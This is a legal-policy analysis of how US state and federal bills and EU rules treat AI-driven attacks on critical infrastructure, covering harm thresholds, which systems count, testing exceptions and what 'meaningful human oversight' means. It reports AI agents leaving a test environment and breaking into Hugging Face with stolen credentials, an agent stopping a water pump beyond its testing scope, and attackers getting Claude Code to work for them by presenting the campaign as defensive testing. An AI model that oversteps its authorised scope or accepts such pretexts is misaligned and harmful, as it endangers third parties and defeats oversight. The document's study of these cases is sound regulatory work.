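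Illinois's SB 3444 applies when at least 100 people are killed or seriously injured, or when there is at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in property", and the harm need not come from a single incident. The bill does not mention cyberattacks, but it counts an agent's conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, which would include most hacking. Its only condition on human involvement is that there be "no meaningful human intervention". An engineer who watches an agent attack a grid and does nothing is not intervening but might be providing oversight under California's SB 53, so the attack could meet the Illinois condition and not the California one.

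Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill keeps SB 53's harm floor and single-incident limit but drops "supervision" from the oversight phrase. Its addition of a "cyber weapon" to the list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons probably matters more. The bill covers a model that gives help with one that is not publicly available, and this part has no human-oversight condition. It could reach a model that helps a hacker write malware for a power station, if the resulting harm is large enough, although the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon".

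Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for being unable to shut a model down, and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. POLITICO's account in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026) lists triggers including at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damages. The power could also be triggered if a model tried to evade a shutdown order, even if nobody was hurt.

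The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses no such figures. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess several risks from their most capable models. One is "cyber offence", which means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure. This includes making attacks easier for people, so the risk category applies even when a human is involved. The code is voluntary, but SB 3444 could have given it legal effect in Illinois. Under the bill, a developer with a comparable safety protocol could have qualified for the shield by agreeing to be bound by the EU requirements.

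| Law or bill | Oversight phrase | Target | Harm floor | Single-incident limit | Duty triggered | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | None for infrastructure attacks; "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" for other crimes | Critical infrastructure; any target for other crimes | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | No | Reasonable care, testing, audits, ability to shut down | Vetoed in 2024 |
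| SB 53, California | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Any | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes | Published framework, incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Same as SB 53 | Any | Same as SB 53 | Yes | Published framework, incident reports | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
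| SB 315, Illinois | Same as SB 53 | Any | Same as SB 53 | Yes | Framework and audits from 2028, incident reports | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 3261, Illinois | Same as SB 53 | Any | Same as SB 53 | Yes | Safety plan, incident reports, ban on unreasonably risky models | Bill; last recorded action 18 February 2026 |
| SB 3444, Illinois | "no meaningful human intervention" | Any | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of "damages to rights in property" | No | Safety protocol and report, as conditions of a liability shield | Bill; last recorded action 22 May 2026 |
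| FRONTIER Act, federal | "no meaningful human oversight or intervention"; none for help with a cyber weapon | Any | Same as SB 53 | Yes | Published framework, annual audit | Bill; introduced July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, federal | None reported | Any reported | 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damages; some triggers need no harm | None reported | Ability to shut down, obedience to federal orders, incident reports | Bill; introduced 23 July 2026 |
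| EU code of practice | None for cyber offence | Any; critical infrastructure is an example | No figure | No | Signatories assess and reduce the risk | Published July 2025; voluntary |

The dates for the two Illinois bills come from the Illinois General Assembly's records for *SB3261* and *SB3444*. Both bills, and the two in Congress, lapse in January 2027 when the current legislative terms end, unless legislators pass them first. Of the three state laws, only California's is already in force.

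### Does a blackout damage property?

Suppose an AI agent's attack cuts power to a region of two million people for two days without destroying any transformers. Businesses lose $2.5 billion in sales, shops and hospitals throw away $150 million of spoiled food and medicine, and nobody is seriously hurt. The attack passes SB 53's $1 billion threshold only if "damage to, or loss of, property" includes lost sales.

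On a narrow reading, something a person owns must be damaged or lost. The spoiled food and medicine count, but they come to only 15% of the floor. The income a restaurant expected to earn during a two-day closure does not count, because it was never the restaurant's property. American courts often draw a similar line in negligence cases, where a business with no injury or property damage usually struggles to recover lost profits.

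The bill's history also supports this reading. SB 1047's clause on infrastructure referred only to "damage", which could easily include the economic cost of an outage, and SB 53 added the word "property".

The broad reading relies on SB 53's definition of property, which can be "tangible or intangible". Money and contractual rights are both property, so a factory that doesn't receive the electricity it contracted for has arguably lost part of its property. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and it would be strange for a law about catastrophes to exclude a multibillion-dollar blackout.

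The California Legislature also specified that a loss in the value of equity, such as a fall in a company's share price, does not count as damage to or loss of property. It may have needed this exclusion even if purely financial losses never counted, because shares are themselves intangible property. Without the exclusion, an incident that cut a company's market value by $1 billion might have passed the floor. Lost sales needed no exclusion if they weren't property in the first place, so the provision supports the broad reading less strongly than it first appears to.

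"Intangible" also has a meaning under the narrow reading. If an agent erased a hospital's records, it would destroy something valuable and intangible that the hospital held, so the word can apply without covering all lost income.

The narrow reading therefore seems better for lost sales, which make up most of this blackout's cost. The case is less clear for the electricity contracts and the money businesses spend on hiring generators. A court could count some of those losses and still find the total well below $1 billion.

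The dispute matters less for a very long blackout, which might meet the threshold by killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It matters most when an outage is wide but fairly short, or when hospitals and shelters cope well. On the narrow reading, a developer could then leave a very costly outage out of its catastrophic-risk assessment because the equipment was sturdy and the hospitals had backup power.

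Other drafters chose different words. The reported trigger in the AI Kill Switch Act, "economic damages", would plainly cover a blackout that causes no physical damage. It is less clear whether SB 3444's "damages to rights in property" would. The right to use one's own factory is a right in property, so an owner whose machines stood idle would have a somewhat better argument under the Illinois bill, though probably not for every lost sale. A legislature that wants to cover service disruption would do better to name it than to rely on a court to read it into the word "property".

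### The case for a very high floor

A high floor gives companies some certainty. Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide which scenarios to test, and "more than 50 people" is easier to apply than "serious disruption". The dispute over property makes the dollar figure less certain, but a company can still tell that a one-hour outage in a small town falls below it.

False alarms are another reason. Swiss infrastructure operators alone filed 200 mandatory cyberattack reports in the first half of 2026. If the law classed a developer's model as "catastrophic" after every such attack with a possible AI connection, officials would spend much of their time on incidents that local staff had already fixed.

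Mistakes do more harm when they lead to a shutdown. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Roll Call reports that the company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. If a hospital or utility relied on a model, an order to shut it down could itself disrupt services. SB 1047 would have required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

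A high threshold also limits the burden on companies. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reports critics' view that the evidence is still too limited to justify regulation and that early safeguards could stifle innovation. A high threshold is a compromise with that view because it confines new duties to outcomes so bad that even a small chance of them seems to justify some administrative work.

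### Would the law act only after a disaster?

SB 53's floor of 51 casualties or $1 billion of damage describes harm that a company must anticipate, so the duty to assess the risk applies before any harm occurs. The objection that nobody can establish such losses until the disaster has happened is therefore only partly right about SB 53. It would be much stronger against a criminal offence that required the harm itself, or against a power to shut down a model that applied only after a certain number of deaths.

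A high threshold lets companies disregard smaller outages, such as the contractor's nine-hour loss of water. No confirmed attack involving AI agents in 2026 is known to have come near SB 53's threshold. If future harm is more like the failure of Braham's water plant than a regional blackout, the law's main duties may never apply to the outages people actually experience.

However, software can repeat an attack with little extra effort, so an agent that can stop one booster station may be able to stop hundreds that use the same controller. A company that takes catastrophic risk seriously would therefore also have to test for the ability to stop one. This argument works well for common equipment but much less well for an accident at one unusual plant. It also depends on treating hundreds of attacks as a single incident.

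The same committee analysis quotes the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warns that acting early on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting could leave society unprepared or make mitigation impossible. Choosing a harm floor does not remove this dilemma, but legislators could revisit the number as evidence arrives. California's annual review is poorly designed for that because the statute does not list the harm floor among the topics it must cover. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must make recommendations on the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. New York's new AI office, by contrast, may recommend any change to that state's act in annual reports from 2028.

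### Reporting below the floor

Legislators can keep a high threshold for the heavier duties while requiring developers to report much smaller events, as SB 1047 would have done. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model autonomously did something its user had not requested.

The enacted laws only partly cover autonomous cyberattacks. Under SB 53, loss of control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, so one injured person is enough. The developer must report the incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois shortened the ordinary deadline to 72 hours but kept the injury requirement. This trigger would not apply if a runaway agent cut off a town's water without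 killing or injuring anyone.

SB 53 also requires a report of "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". If an attack could easily have killed hundreds but killed three, the phrase might cover those three deaths, because a catastrophic risk existed and caused some harm, or it might cover only harm above the threshold. SB 3261 repeats the figures of 50 people and $1 billion in its equivalent provision, so that bill requires harm above the threshold. SB 53's shorter wording could also cover harm below it.

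SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the incident is a useful test of the law. Public accounts describe no injury and no loss approaching $1 billion. Another reporting trigger applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials, but it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI or only broke through its defences. California may therefore have had no right to a report on the clearest case yet of agents attacking a target that nobody had chosen.

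The FRONTIER Act would treat any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured. That makes it a better trigger for near misses, but the bill would need to define "loss of control" so that companies don't have to report minor errors, such as an agent opening the wrong file. SB 3261 also covers loss of control without injury, but only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Neither trigger includes service disruption, so a developer could leave unreported an agent that stopped a pump while still under its user's control. The EU AI Act does include serious disruption of critical infrastructure in its definition of a "serious incident".

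## Which systems and which acts the standard covers

The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to a cyberattack on any target. A legislature that wanted a rule specifically for power, water, ports and hospitals would have to decide which computers the rule covers. It could define how severe the loss of a system must be for the system to qualify, as the United States does, or list the protected sectors, as the European Union does.

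### A description and a list

American statutes usually borrow their definition of critical infrastructure from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, now at 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e). It covers physical or virtual systems "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or national public health or safety. Senator Mark Warner's bill on AI security, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), uses the same wording. The definition has no list of systems and no numerical threshold, so whoever applies it has to estimate what would happen if a system failed.

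The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022, which sets cybersecurity duties, lists sectors such as energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. It generally exempts organisations with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover, unless their failure could seriously affect public safety or health. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, adopted alongside it, deals mostly with other hazards, such as storms and sabotage. Governments pick individual operators from its listed sectors after considering how many people rely on each one, how long a disruption would last and whether there are alternatives. So the EU also estimates consequences, but only within sectors that legislators have named.

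Both directives impose duties on operators but create no offence for attackers. A legislature that copied the lists into a criminal code would be using them for a purpose their drafters did not intend.

### How much of the economy is critical?

The American definition has already been reused in that way. Matthew Mittelsteadt (2024), in *Critical Risks*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that it can cover almost anything. Officials divide critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, one of which, commercial facilities, includes casinos, hotels and 2.1 million office buildings. CISA's profile of the chemical sector mentions perfume and vehicle paint. By CISA's figures, three of the sectors together make up more than half of the US economy.

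Mittelsteadt traces this to the period after the attacks of September 2001, when officials wanted companies and agencies to exchange warnings. Including too many companies did little harm until Congress imposed regulations on the same sectors. The category may still be growing. The National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a September bill that would have the Department of Homeland Security treat genetic data systems as critical infrastructure.

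The objection seems stronger against the sectors than against the statute's wording. A judge trying a hacker would probably read "so vital to the United States" more strictly than an agency deciding whom to warn. But a strict reading would cover too little, since hardly any single waterworks is vital to the whole country. A court could exclude the water plant in Braham, Minnesota, under the same phrase that an agency could apply to a perfume factory.

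Defenders of a broad definition can reply that a closed list leaves out suppliers that many listed operators depend on. Fortune (2025) reported that store shelves at the grocery chain Whole Foods went bare after hackers attacked one of its suppliers, even though nobody had attacked the shops themselves. NIS2 partly addresses this by listing cloud providers and companies that manage other firms' IT, but a list can't cover kinds of supplier that its drafters didn't think of.

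A middle option is to designate individual entities. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Recommendation 5.1* (2022) would have the Department of Homeland Security do this based on how their impairment would affect critical national functions. Senator Tom Cotton's bill on stopping drones similarly covers sites that the department labels "high risk", including at least nuclear plants, key substations and grid control centres, according to CBS News' *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped*. Designation gives operators certainty, but it suits a criminal offence less well. Defendants could not have known that a target was on a secret list, but publishing the list would help attackers choose targets.

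### The supermarket fridges

Hackers took over refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets and let the food warm up. Asianet Newsable's *Who Is Hacking Europe’s Supermarket Fridges?* dates the attack to 12 October 2026. France's finance minister said the attack affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to Abasto's *Hackers Strike Supermarket Freezers Across Europe Again*, and police reported fires as well as spoiled food. Eastern Eye's *European supermarkets hit by second wave of freezer cyberattacks after France incident* reports that the hackers also disabled alarms in some shops.

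A second wave reached Belgium, Sweden and several other countries in the early hours of 2 November. The head of a Belgian refrigeration company, quoted in Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (2026), thought the method was the same as in the first wave. As of early November, however, investigators had not identified the attackers or linked the two waves. Experts blamed old controllers connected to the internet, some with default passwords, and found no evidence that AI was involved, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). The attacks are therefore useful only for testing the standard's definition of the target.

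Neither definition covers them well. American officials count food and shops among their sectors, but spoiled stock in 7% of a country's supermarkets is hardly a debilitating national event. In Europe, the NIS2 food sector consists of wholesale distribution and industrial production, which excludes a shop that sells only to the public but would include a large food factory. At one such factory in Israel, an intruder reprogrammed the refrigeration and destroyed three compressors, according to a security firm cited in Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*.

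The fridges also show the problem with suppliers. Abasto reports that the French chain Coopérative U gets its controllers through refrigeration contractors. The Belgian company manages the systems of hundreds of shops. An agent that broke into one contractor might reach all of its customers. NIS2's category for managed IT services might cover a large contractor, but it isn't obvious that a refrigeration engineer belongs there.

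French shoppers could mostly buy their food elsewhere, but many could not have done so if the same attack had reached 7,000 supermarkets. This suggests that a standard should count food supply as a protected service and use the size of the disruption to determine which attacks are serious enough to be covered.

### Four harder cases

| System | US definition, read strictly | EU lists | The difficulty |
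|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital billing office | Probably outside | Inside, as part of the hospital | Patients may or may not lose care |
| Port booking software | Inside only if the port is nationally important | Inside if the port runs it; an outside supplier might count as a cloud provider | The cranes work, but lorries cannot collect containers |
| Cloud provider used by utilities | Probably inside if many utilities depend on it | Inside | The same company also stores holiday photographs |
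| Village water system | Outside | Usually below the size limit, unless its failure could seriously affect public health | The village has no other water |

It is hard to decide whether the standard should cover billing systems. In 2021 hackers locked Colonial Pipeline's billing systems with ransomware, the company stopped pumping, and American drivers queued for fuel. A rule that protected only control computers would not have covered that attack. But if the rule protected everything a hospital owns, stealing some invoices would count as an attack on infrastructure.

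Both mistakes come from defining coverage by the type of computer. A better definition would name the services, such as hospital care, drinking water and cargo handling, and cover any computer they depend on. It would cover the billing office's computers if losing them stopped the hospital from treating people. It would also cover the cloud provider, but only the part of its business that keeps the utilities running. This definition is less certain, because an outsider can't always tell which computers a hospital needs. That uncertainty is tolerable in a developer's duty to test its models, but a criminal offence would be fairer if it required that the defendant knew of the dependence or ignored an obvious risk of it.

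Under the American wording, a prosecutor in the village case would have to prove severity twice, because they would have to show that the water system was vital to the nation before a court considered how long the water was off. A legislature that already sets a minimum for harm doesn't need a second one in the definition of the target. Without that second minimum, the law would treat a village that loses its water for a month as seriously as a suburb.

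### What the agent has to do

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* sorts what it prohibits into seven categories, including obtaining information through unauthorised access, knowingly causing damage by sending code or commands, and trafficking in passwords. For infrastructure, four acts matter most:

- Intrusion: the agent gets into a system without permission.
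- Damage: it alters or erases data, programs or settings. US law counts any impairment of a system's integrity or availability, so changing a pump's set point is damage even if nothing breaks.
- Denial of service: it makes a system unusable, for instance by flooding it with traffic, perhaps without ever getting in.
- Placing access: it leaves behind an account or a program that lets somebody return later.

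A workable definition would cover any unauthorised act that alters, disables or blocks a computer on which a protected service depends, or that leaves behind the means of doing so. This would include flooding a computer with traffic, which a definition based only on intrusion would miss, and creating a hidden account, which one based only on damage might miss. Looking around a system without doing any of these things would not qualify.

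### Should spying on a grid operator count?

That last exclusion is open to dispute. A document in the National Security Archive describes how Russian hackers broke into energy companies' networks and moved through them, collecting information about industrial control systems. The US Treasury announced sanctions on five entities and nineteen people in March 2018, partly in response. The hackers turned nothing off, but the information they collected has few obvious uses other than attacking those systems.

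According to MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Aims for Cyber Task Force Focused on Chinese Threats*, US agencies disclosed in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had kept access for years to IT systems connected with energy, water, transport and communications. Mittelsteadt cites the FBI director's report that Chinese hackers had planted malware intended to shut down such targets.

The argument for counting all of this is that a defender who finds an intruder in a grid operator's network cannot tell a spy from a saboteur, and moving from spying to sabotage may take a single command. An AI agent may do so without a pause for a person to reconsider. The argument against is that governments routinely spy on each other's infrastructure, and unauthorised access to obtain information is already a crime. If copying a grid operator's emails counted as an attack on infrastructure, the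 term would no longer distinguish stealing information from causing a blackout.

It is probably better to draw the line based on what the intruder leaves behind. Copying documents should remain ordinary hacking, but planting a way to open the breakers later should count if it also creates the degree of risk the standard requires. The standard would not cover a spy who memorises the whole network and leaves nothing behind, though a duty to report intrusions still could. An AI agent's purpose may also be easier to prove than a human spy's, because someone often has to give the agent a goal in plain language, and investigators may recover it.

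### Aggravated damage and "substantial impairment"

Three US senators proposed a separate offence for the worst cases in the *International Cybercrime Prevention Act* (U.S. Congress, 2018). Four senators introduced a nearly identical bill in 2021, according to Patrick Coyle, who writes a newsletter on security legislation. Neither became law. A prosecutor would have had to prove that:

- the defendant committed a felony under the existing hacking law;
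- in doing so, the defendant knowingly damaged a "critical infrastructure computer", or tried to;
- the damage substantially impaired either the computer or the infrastructure associated with it, or would have done so if the attempt had succeeded.

The penalty was up to 20 years in prison, generally on top of the sentence for the hacking itself, with no possibility of probation.

The bill does not define "substantial impairment", but the test is met if either the computer or the infrastructure is substantially impaired. Suppose an intruder disables the controller at a large city's waterworks and the staff run the pumps by hand. This meets the test even if no one loses water, because the controller no longer works. If the intruder instead slows one pump slightly for an hour, neither the computer nor the water supply is substantially impaired.

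Coyle says the infrastructure branch would also let prosecutors charge an attack that used an office computer as a route into a control system. This seems right only if the office computer counts as a "critical infrastructure computer", another term the bill leaves undefined, or if the attacker went on to damage a computer that does.

The bill defines critical infrastructure more strictly than the usual American definition does. The loss of a system must have "catastrophic regional or national effects", although the bill expressly includes voting systems. *International Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2021 Section by Section Analysis* (Office of Senator Whitehouse, 2021) lists dams, power plants and hospitals as examples of what the offence would protect. But losing one ordinary hospital would rarely be catastrophic for a region, so the 2018 wording might have excluded some of the facilities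 its sponsors wanted to protect.

Other legislators have set far lower thresholds. The Florida Legislature (2024) made it a felony to knowingly and intentionally tamper with critical infrastructure if the damage is at least $200, or if restoring an impaired function costs at least $200 in labour and supplies. An afternoon of a technician's work at the booster station would probably meet that threshold. The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Law* measure on interference with critical infrastructure, in force since 1 October 2026, covers unauthorised acts that interrupt or impair the infrastructure's functioning, as well as acts intended to do so.

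The proposed *Protecting Critical Infrastructure Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would impose 30 years to life in prison for a computer offence that "involves critical infrastructure", as the PATRIOT Act defines it. The clause has no test of impairment, so if a court read the term to cover the broad official sectors, someone who hacked into a perfume factory's email could face at least 30 years. "Substantial impairment" is a vague test, but it's much better than having no impairment test.

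It would still be a poor fit for unsupervised agents. A person who tells an agent to stop the pumps knowingly causes the damage when it succeeds, but the contractor who slept while his agent got into a booster station on its own did not knowingly cause damage, no matter how careless he was.

### Testing, defence and research

A hospital may hire testers to break into its computers, and outlawing this would make the hospital less safe. Testers rely on the owner's consent and an agreed scope, which lists the machines they may touch. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that AI agents strain this arrangement because, unlike traditional tools, they are not confined to a limited set of actions on specified targets. Even an ordinary network scan can disrupt delicate control equipment, so consent to test such equipment should probably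 cover the methods as well as the targets, and testing is safer if it starts on a copy of the system. Warner's bill would give infrastructure operators a secure test-bed where they could try new models before release.

The exception for self-defence is narrow. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, give the rule of thumb that a company may generally act within its own network but takes a legal risk when it acts outside it. A water utility can divert an intruder to a decoy, for example, but can't break into the server the attack came from. This limit also protects third parties, because attackers often work through machines they have taken over from somebody else, and a utility's defensive agent that struck back might disable a hospital.

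Security research is a harder case because researchers often work without anyone's consent. In August 2026, weeks before the French attack, the security company Claroty reported flaws in supermarket refrigeration controllers and found many of the controllers open to the internet, according to Abasto. A law that deterred such research would not have made those systems safer. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting people engaged "solely" in "good faith" security research. *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), from the digital-rights group EFF, objects that the policy is only a promise of restraint and falls far short of protecting researchers.

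A statutory exception would be firmer. It could safely cover researchers who examine equipment they own or record which devices are exposed. It should not cover sending commands to a working waterworks without the utility's agreement, because a command sent in good faith can still stop a pump.

Governments will also exempt their own operations, and the wording of the exemption matters more now that companies may carry them out. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes an August 2026 presidential memorandum that allows approved companies to conduct operations against foreign cybercriminals under federal control, except operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone. The memorandum does not rule out AI agents, so an exemption for anything an official has approved could cover an agent that nobody is watching. Tying the exemption to a specific operation and its limits would be safer.

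### When a test strays

The contractor at the booster station had permission to test an office network. His client could not consent on behalf of the waterworks, so the exception for authorised testing should cover only the client's systems. The same limit should apply to an AI company whose agents leave a test and break into someone else's servers.

Leaving the exception does not alone make the tester guilty, since he never meant to break in. But Raghavan and colleagues warn that an agent's autonomy does not shield the organisation behind it. An agent that enters a third party's systems could create criminal and civil liability, possibly for the network operator, the software developer and the organisation that deployed it. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed in October 2026, is more direct. It would apply the hacking law to operators who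 knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A test of the operator's recklessness would be clearer, since it is doubtful that software can knowingly disregard a risk.

A rule for tests that accidentally reach the wrong system has to encourage testers to report their mistakes without giving criminals an excuse. If a single wrong connection were a crime, a tester would have a strong reason to hide it, and a waterworks might not learn of the intrusion until a pump stopped. But the rule can't excuse everything called a "test", because criminals would use that label, as ARTEX users already do when they present their requests to AI models as penetration testing.

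A sensible compromise would protect a tester who had blocked outside connections, kept a way to stop the agent, and stopped it and told the stranger as soon as he learned of the mistake. Requiring a person to approve any new target would also help. Happe and colleagues regard human approval as a guard against accidents by honest users like him, not against criminals, who can simply approve the attack. The protection should end once he knows where the agent is, making him responsible for any command he lets it send after that. It should shield him only from punishment, so the utility should still be able to claim its costs from him if the homes on the hill lost their water.

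## The human-oversight condition

The contractor at the booster station was asleep when his agent stopped the pump. Under a law with a human-oversight condition, a court would have to decide what he needed to be doing for his supervision to count. The American laws that contain the condition require oversight to be "meaningful" but don't define the word.

### Autonomy is not the absence of oversight

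Autonomy is what an agent can do on its own, while oversight is what a person knows about the agent's work, approves and can stop. The two can vary separately. An agent that could break into a power company unaided is still under close oversight if it has to wait for a person's approval before each command.

A program much simpler than an AI system can also run without human oversight. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites *United States v. Morris*, a 1991 case in which an appeals court upheld a man's hacking conviction. His self-copying program, which contained no AI, had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

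A developer can measure a model's autonomy in a laboratory before releasing it, but can't test whether a user will supervise it during an attack. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes a possible future system that could do work that would take tens of experienced hackers months. An attacker might direct such a system at a whole sector, such as energy providers, and leave it to work through the targets unsupervised.

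### A phrase from the weapons debate

Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about how much control people should keep over weapons that select their own targets. A 2012 US Defense Department directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls this arguably the first official reference to human control. The British campaign group Article 36 then coined the phrase "meaningful human control", and Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits the group with making the idea central to the debate.

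*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), written for diplomats in Geneva, bases the phrase "meaningful human control" on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates they should, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. Some human control is therefore necessary, and it has to be substantial. Article 36 (2016) explained that the word "meaningful" mainly indicates that someone still has to define the necessary control. A legislature that uses the word without defining it has not specified what control the law requires.

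Weapons negotiators have not defined the human-oversight condition. On 21 November 2026 they gave a group of experts two more years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* notes that any one country can block an agreement in that forum.

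Philosophers have extended the idea to AI in general. *Meaningful human control* (2021) builds on two conditions proposed by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person who designs or operates the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to bear responsibility for it.

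Tracking would be a strange test for a criminal court. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an argument that the system must respond to the reasons that ought to count, not just those that motivate the person in charge. On that view, an agent that obeys a saboteur perfectly is outside meaningful human control because the saboteur's reasons are bad. Every deliberate attack would then meet the condition, so it could not be used to distinguish between them.

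The weapons debate also treats the human as a safeguard. An officer, for example, must spare civilians and call off a strike when circumstances change. A saboteur overseeing an AI agent is a much weaker safeguard, though he may still back out from fear or keep the agent to his intended target.

### California's attempt to spell it out

California's SB 833 was more specific about what oversight requires. The bill covered AI that state agencies use to run critical infrastructure, not AI used by attackers, but its drafters also had to define human oversight. Senator Jerry McNerney wanted his bill to put "a human in the loop", according to his office's *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*. A person would have had to monitor each system in real time and approve any action before the system carried it out.

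The approval requirement got weaker as the bill advanced. The March 2025 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 833* (2025) exempted an existing system if pausing for oversight would destabilise it. By July, the bill let an agency switch to periodic review if its oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive", according to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) defends this as necessary flexibility and notes that the state's grid operator already uses machine learning in real-time operations. But the fastest systems would probably have received the weakest oversight, even though people are least able to catch their mistakes.

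The same committee analysis compares the bill with the EU AI Act, which requires appropriate human oversight of high-risk systems. Both require supervision of lawful equipment, for which periodic review may be better than nothing. In a law on attacks, periodic review would be far too lenient a standard, because a saboteur who read his agent's log once a week could claim to have supervised it.

SB 833 passed the state Senate by 37 votes to 0. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 833* (2025) estimated that oversight and assessments might cost agencies tens of millions of dollars a year. A year later the committee held the bill back, according to its *Suspense File Hearing* (2026), an unofficial list of results from 13 August. RCRC's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 700 Bills* (2026) treats that outcome as the effective end of a bill. The committee's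 list gives no reason for the decision, so we can only guess whether cost played a part.

### Four questions about a supervisor

The debate over autonomous weapons offers definitions of human control that would be more useful to a court. Human Rights Watch (2016) describes control as covering the choice of target and the time, place, method and effects of an attack. The advocacy group Article 36 adds accurate information, timely judgement and the ability to intervene. A court could adapt these criteria to cyberattacks by asking four questions about the supposed supervisor.

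| Part | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Target and effect | Did he choose or approve this system, and what the agent did to it? | He approved a test of an office network, and the agent stopped a pump |
| Information | Did he know enough to understand what he was approving? | The agent wrongly reported that the pump's controller belonged to the client |
| Time and power | Could he have stopped the agent before the harm? | He saw the command two seconds before it took effect |
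| Judgement | Did he actually consider the decision? | He approved 400 requests in a minute |

Oversight should count as meaningful only if the answer to all four questions is yes. A person who fully understands an attack but cannot stop it is not meaningfully overseeing it. A stricter test for oversight also widens any law that covers only unsupervised attacks, because more attacks then qualify as unsupervised.

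The questions should apply to the act that did the harm, not to the whole operation. Article 36 worried that "an attack" would be interpreted so broadly that one approval covered a long series of strikes. It argued that a machine should not go from one attack to the next without fresh human judgement, and that human control shrinks as a weapon operates over a larger area or for longer. Similarly, a hacker who approves the objective "shut down water systems in this state" has exercised very little oversight over the agent's decision to target a particular village's well.

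Just Security recommends requiring executive-level approval and a documented risk assessment for high-risk American operations that use highly autonomous agents. Such written authorisation might show that an official approved the target and the intended effect, but it could not show that anyone was able to stop the agent six hours later.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that is a good test of these questions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The hackers got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help by presenting the work as defensive security testing. They used it to target roughly 30 organisations, including banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic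 estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

Descriptions of the human role in the attack Anthropic reported vary. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* called it the first documented "fully automated" cyberattack, while also reporting that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* said that humans supervised it. Anthropic's report refers to "minimal human oversight" in one place and "human supervision" in another.

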